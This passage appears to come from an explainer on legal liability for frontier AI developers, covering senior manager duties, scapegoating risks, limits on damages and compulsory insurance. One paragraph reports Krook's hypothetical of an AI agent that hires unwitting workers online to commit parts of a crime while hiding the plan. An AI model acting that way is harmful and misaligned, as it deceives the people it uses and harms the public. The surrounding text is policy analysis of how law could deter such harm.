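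The UK regime already applies to banks that use AI. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority for guidance on what assurance senior managers should have about AI that could harm customers. Such guidance would help at a bank, but a frontier developer will have no equivalent regime unless a legislature creates one.

Assigning duties in advance could also help where criminal law fails because most serious crimes require intent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes how an AI agent could hire people online to do separate parts of a crime without telling them about the plan. The workers might be innocent, and the law does not recognise the agent as having a guilty mind. Krook would make developers answer for public harm and systemic risks through corporate governance duties and offences that do not require intent.

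### Would named officers become scapegoats?

A company could give the title of "responsible officer" to someone with no power to stop a release, then blame that person when the release causes harm. Legislators can reduce this risk by requiring the company to name whoever has the power to approve the decision. If the decision is whether to restart a dangerous test, that person might be a vice-president rather than the engineer on call. A "reasonable steps" standard also protects an officer who warned against the restart in writing but was overruled, provided that whoever overruled the officer must answer for doing so.

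Regulators can penalise a company as well as an individual. UK regulators fined TSB £48.65 million over the same failures for which they fined Abarca. But personal penalties could discourage capable people from taking safety jobs, or encourage those who do to spend their time recording that they had been careful. Abarca's fine of £81,620 is much less likely to put off good candidates than a prison sentence would be.

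### Does liability come too late for a catastrophe?

Damages can pay to replace spoiled medicines but can't bring back people who died in a pandemic. Supporters of liability reply that its main purpose is to change what companies do before harm occurs. The Future of Life Institute argues that strict liability would give developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before release.

The incentive weakens when the harm is greater than the company's ability to pay. Suppose a company worth $500 billion is considering a release that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected liability is only:

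0.001 × $500 billion = $500 million

A company that cared only about money would spend up to $500 million to remove the risk, when $10 billion would be worth spending.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts correct this by awarding punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. If people expect one $10 trillion disaster for every 10,000 accidents like the one in the warehouse, each accident should cost the developer an extra $1 billion. The company would then pay for the catastrophic risk while it still could. However, nobody can measure that ratio with much confidence. The US Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, which would usually keep them below $100 million for a $10 million loss.

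Compulsory insurance is another option. Each US nuclear plant must carry $500 million of private insurance, and plant operators share further costs after a serious accident, up to a legal limit. A similar pool for AI would give developers a reason to watch one another's safety practices. The EU directive lets member states create funds, preferably without public money, for victims whose claims fail because the liable company is insolvent.

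Neither insurance nor a fund could cover $10 trillion of harm. At that scale, a rule that blocks a release until the developer produces evidence of safety has an advantage over any claim for damages, because it doesn't depend on the developer or its victims surviving the accident.
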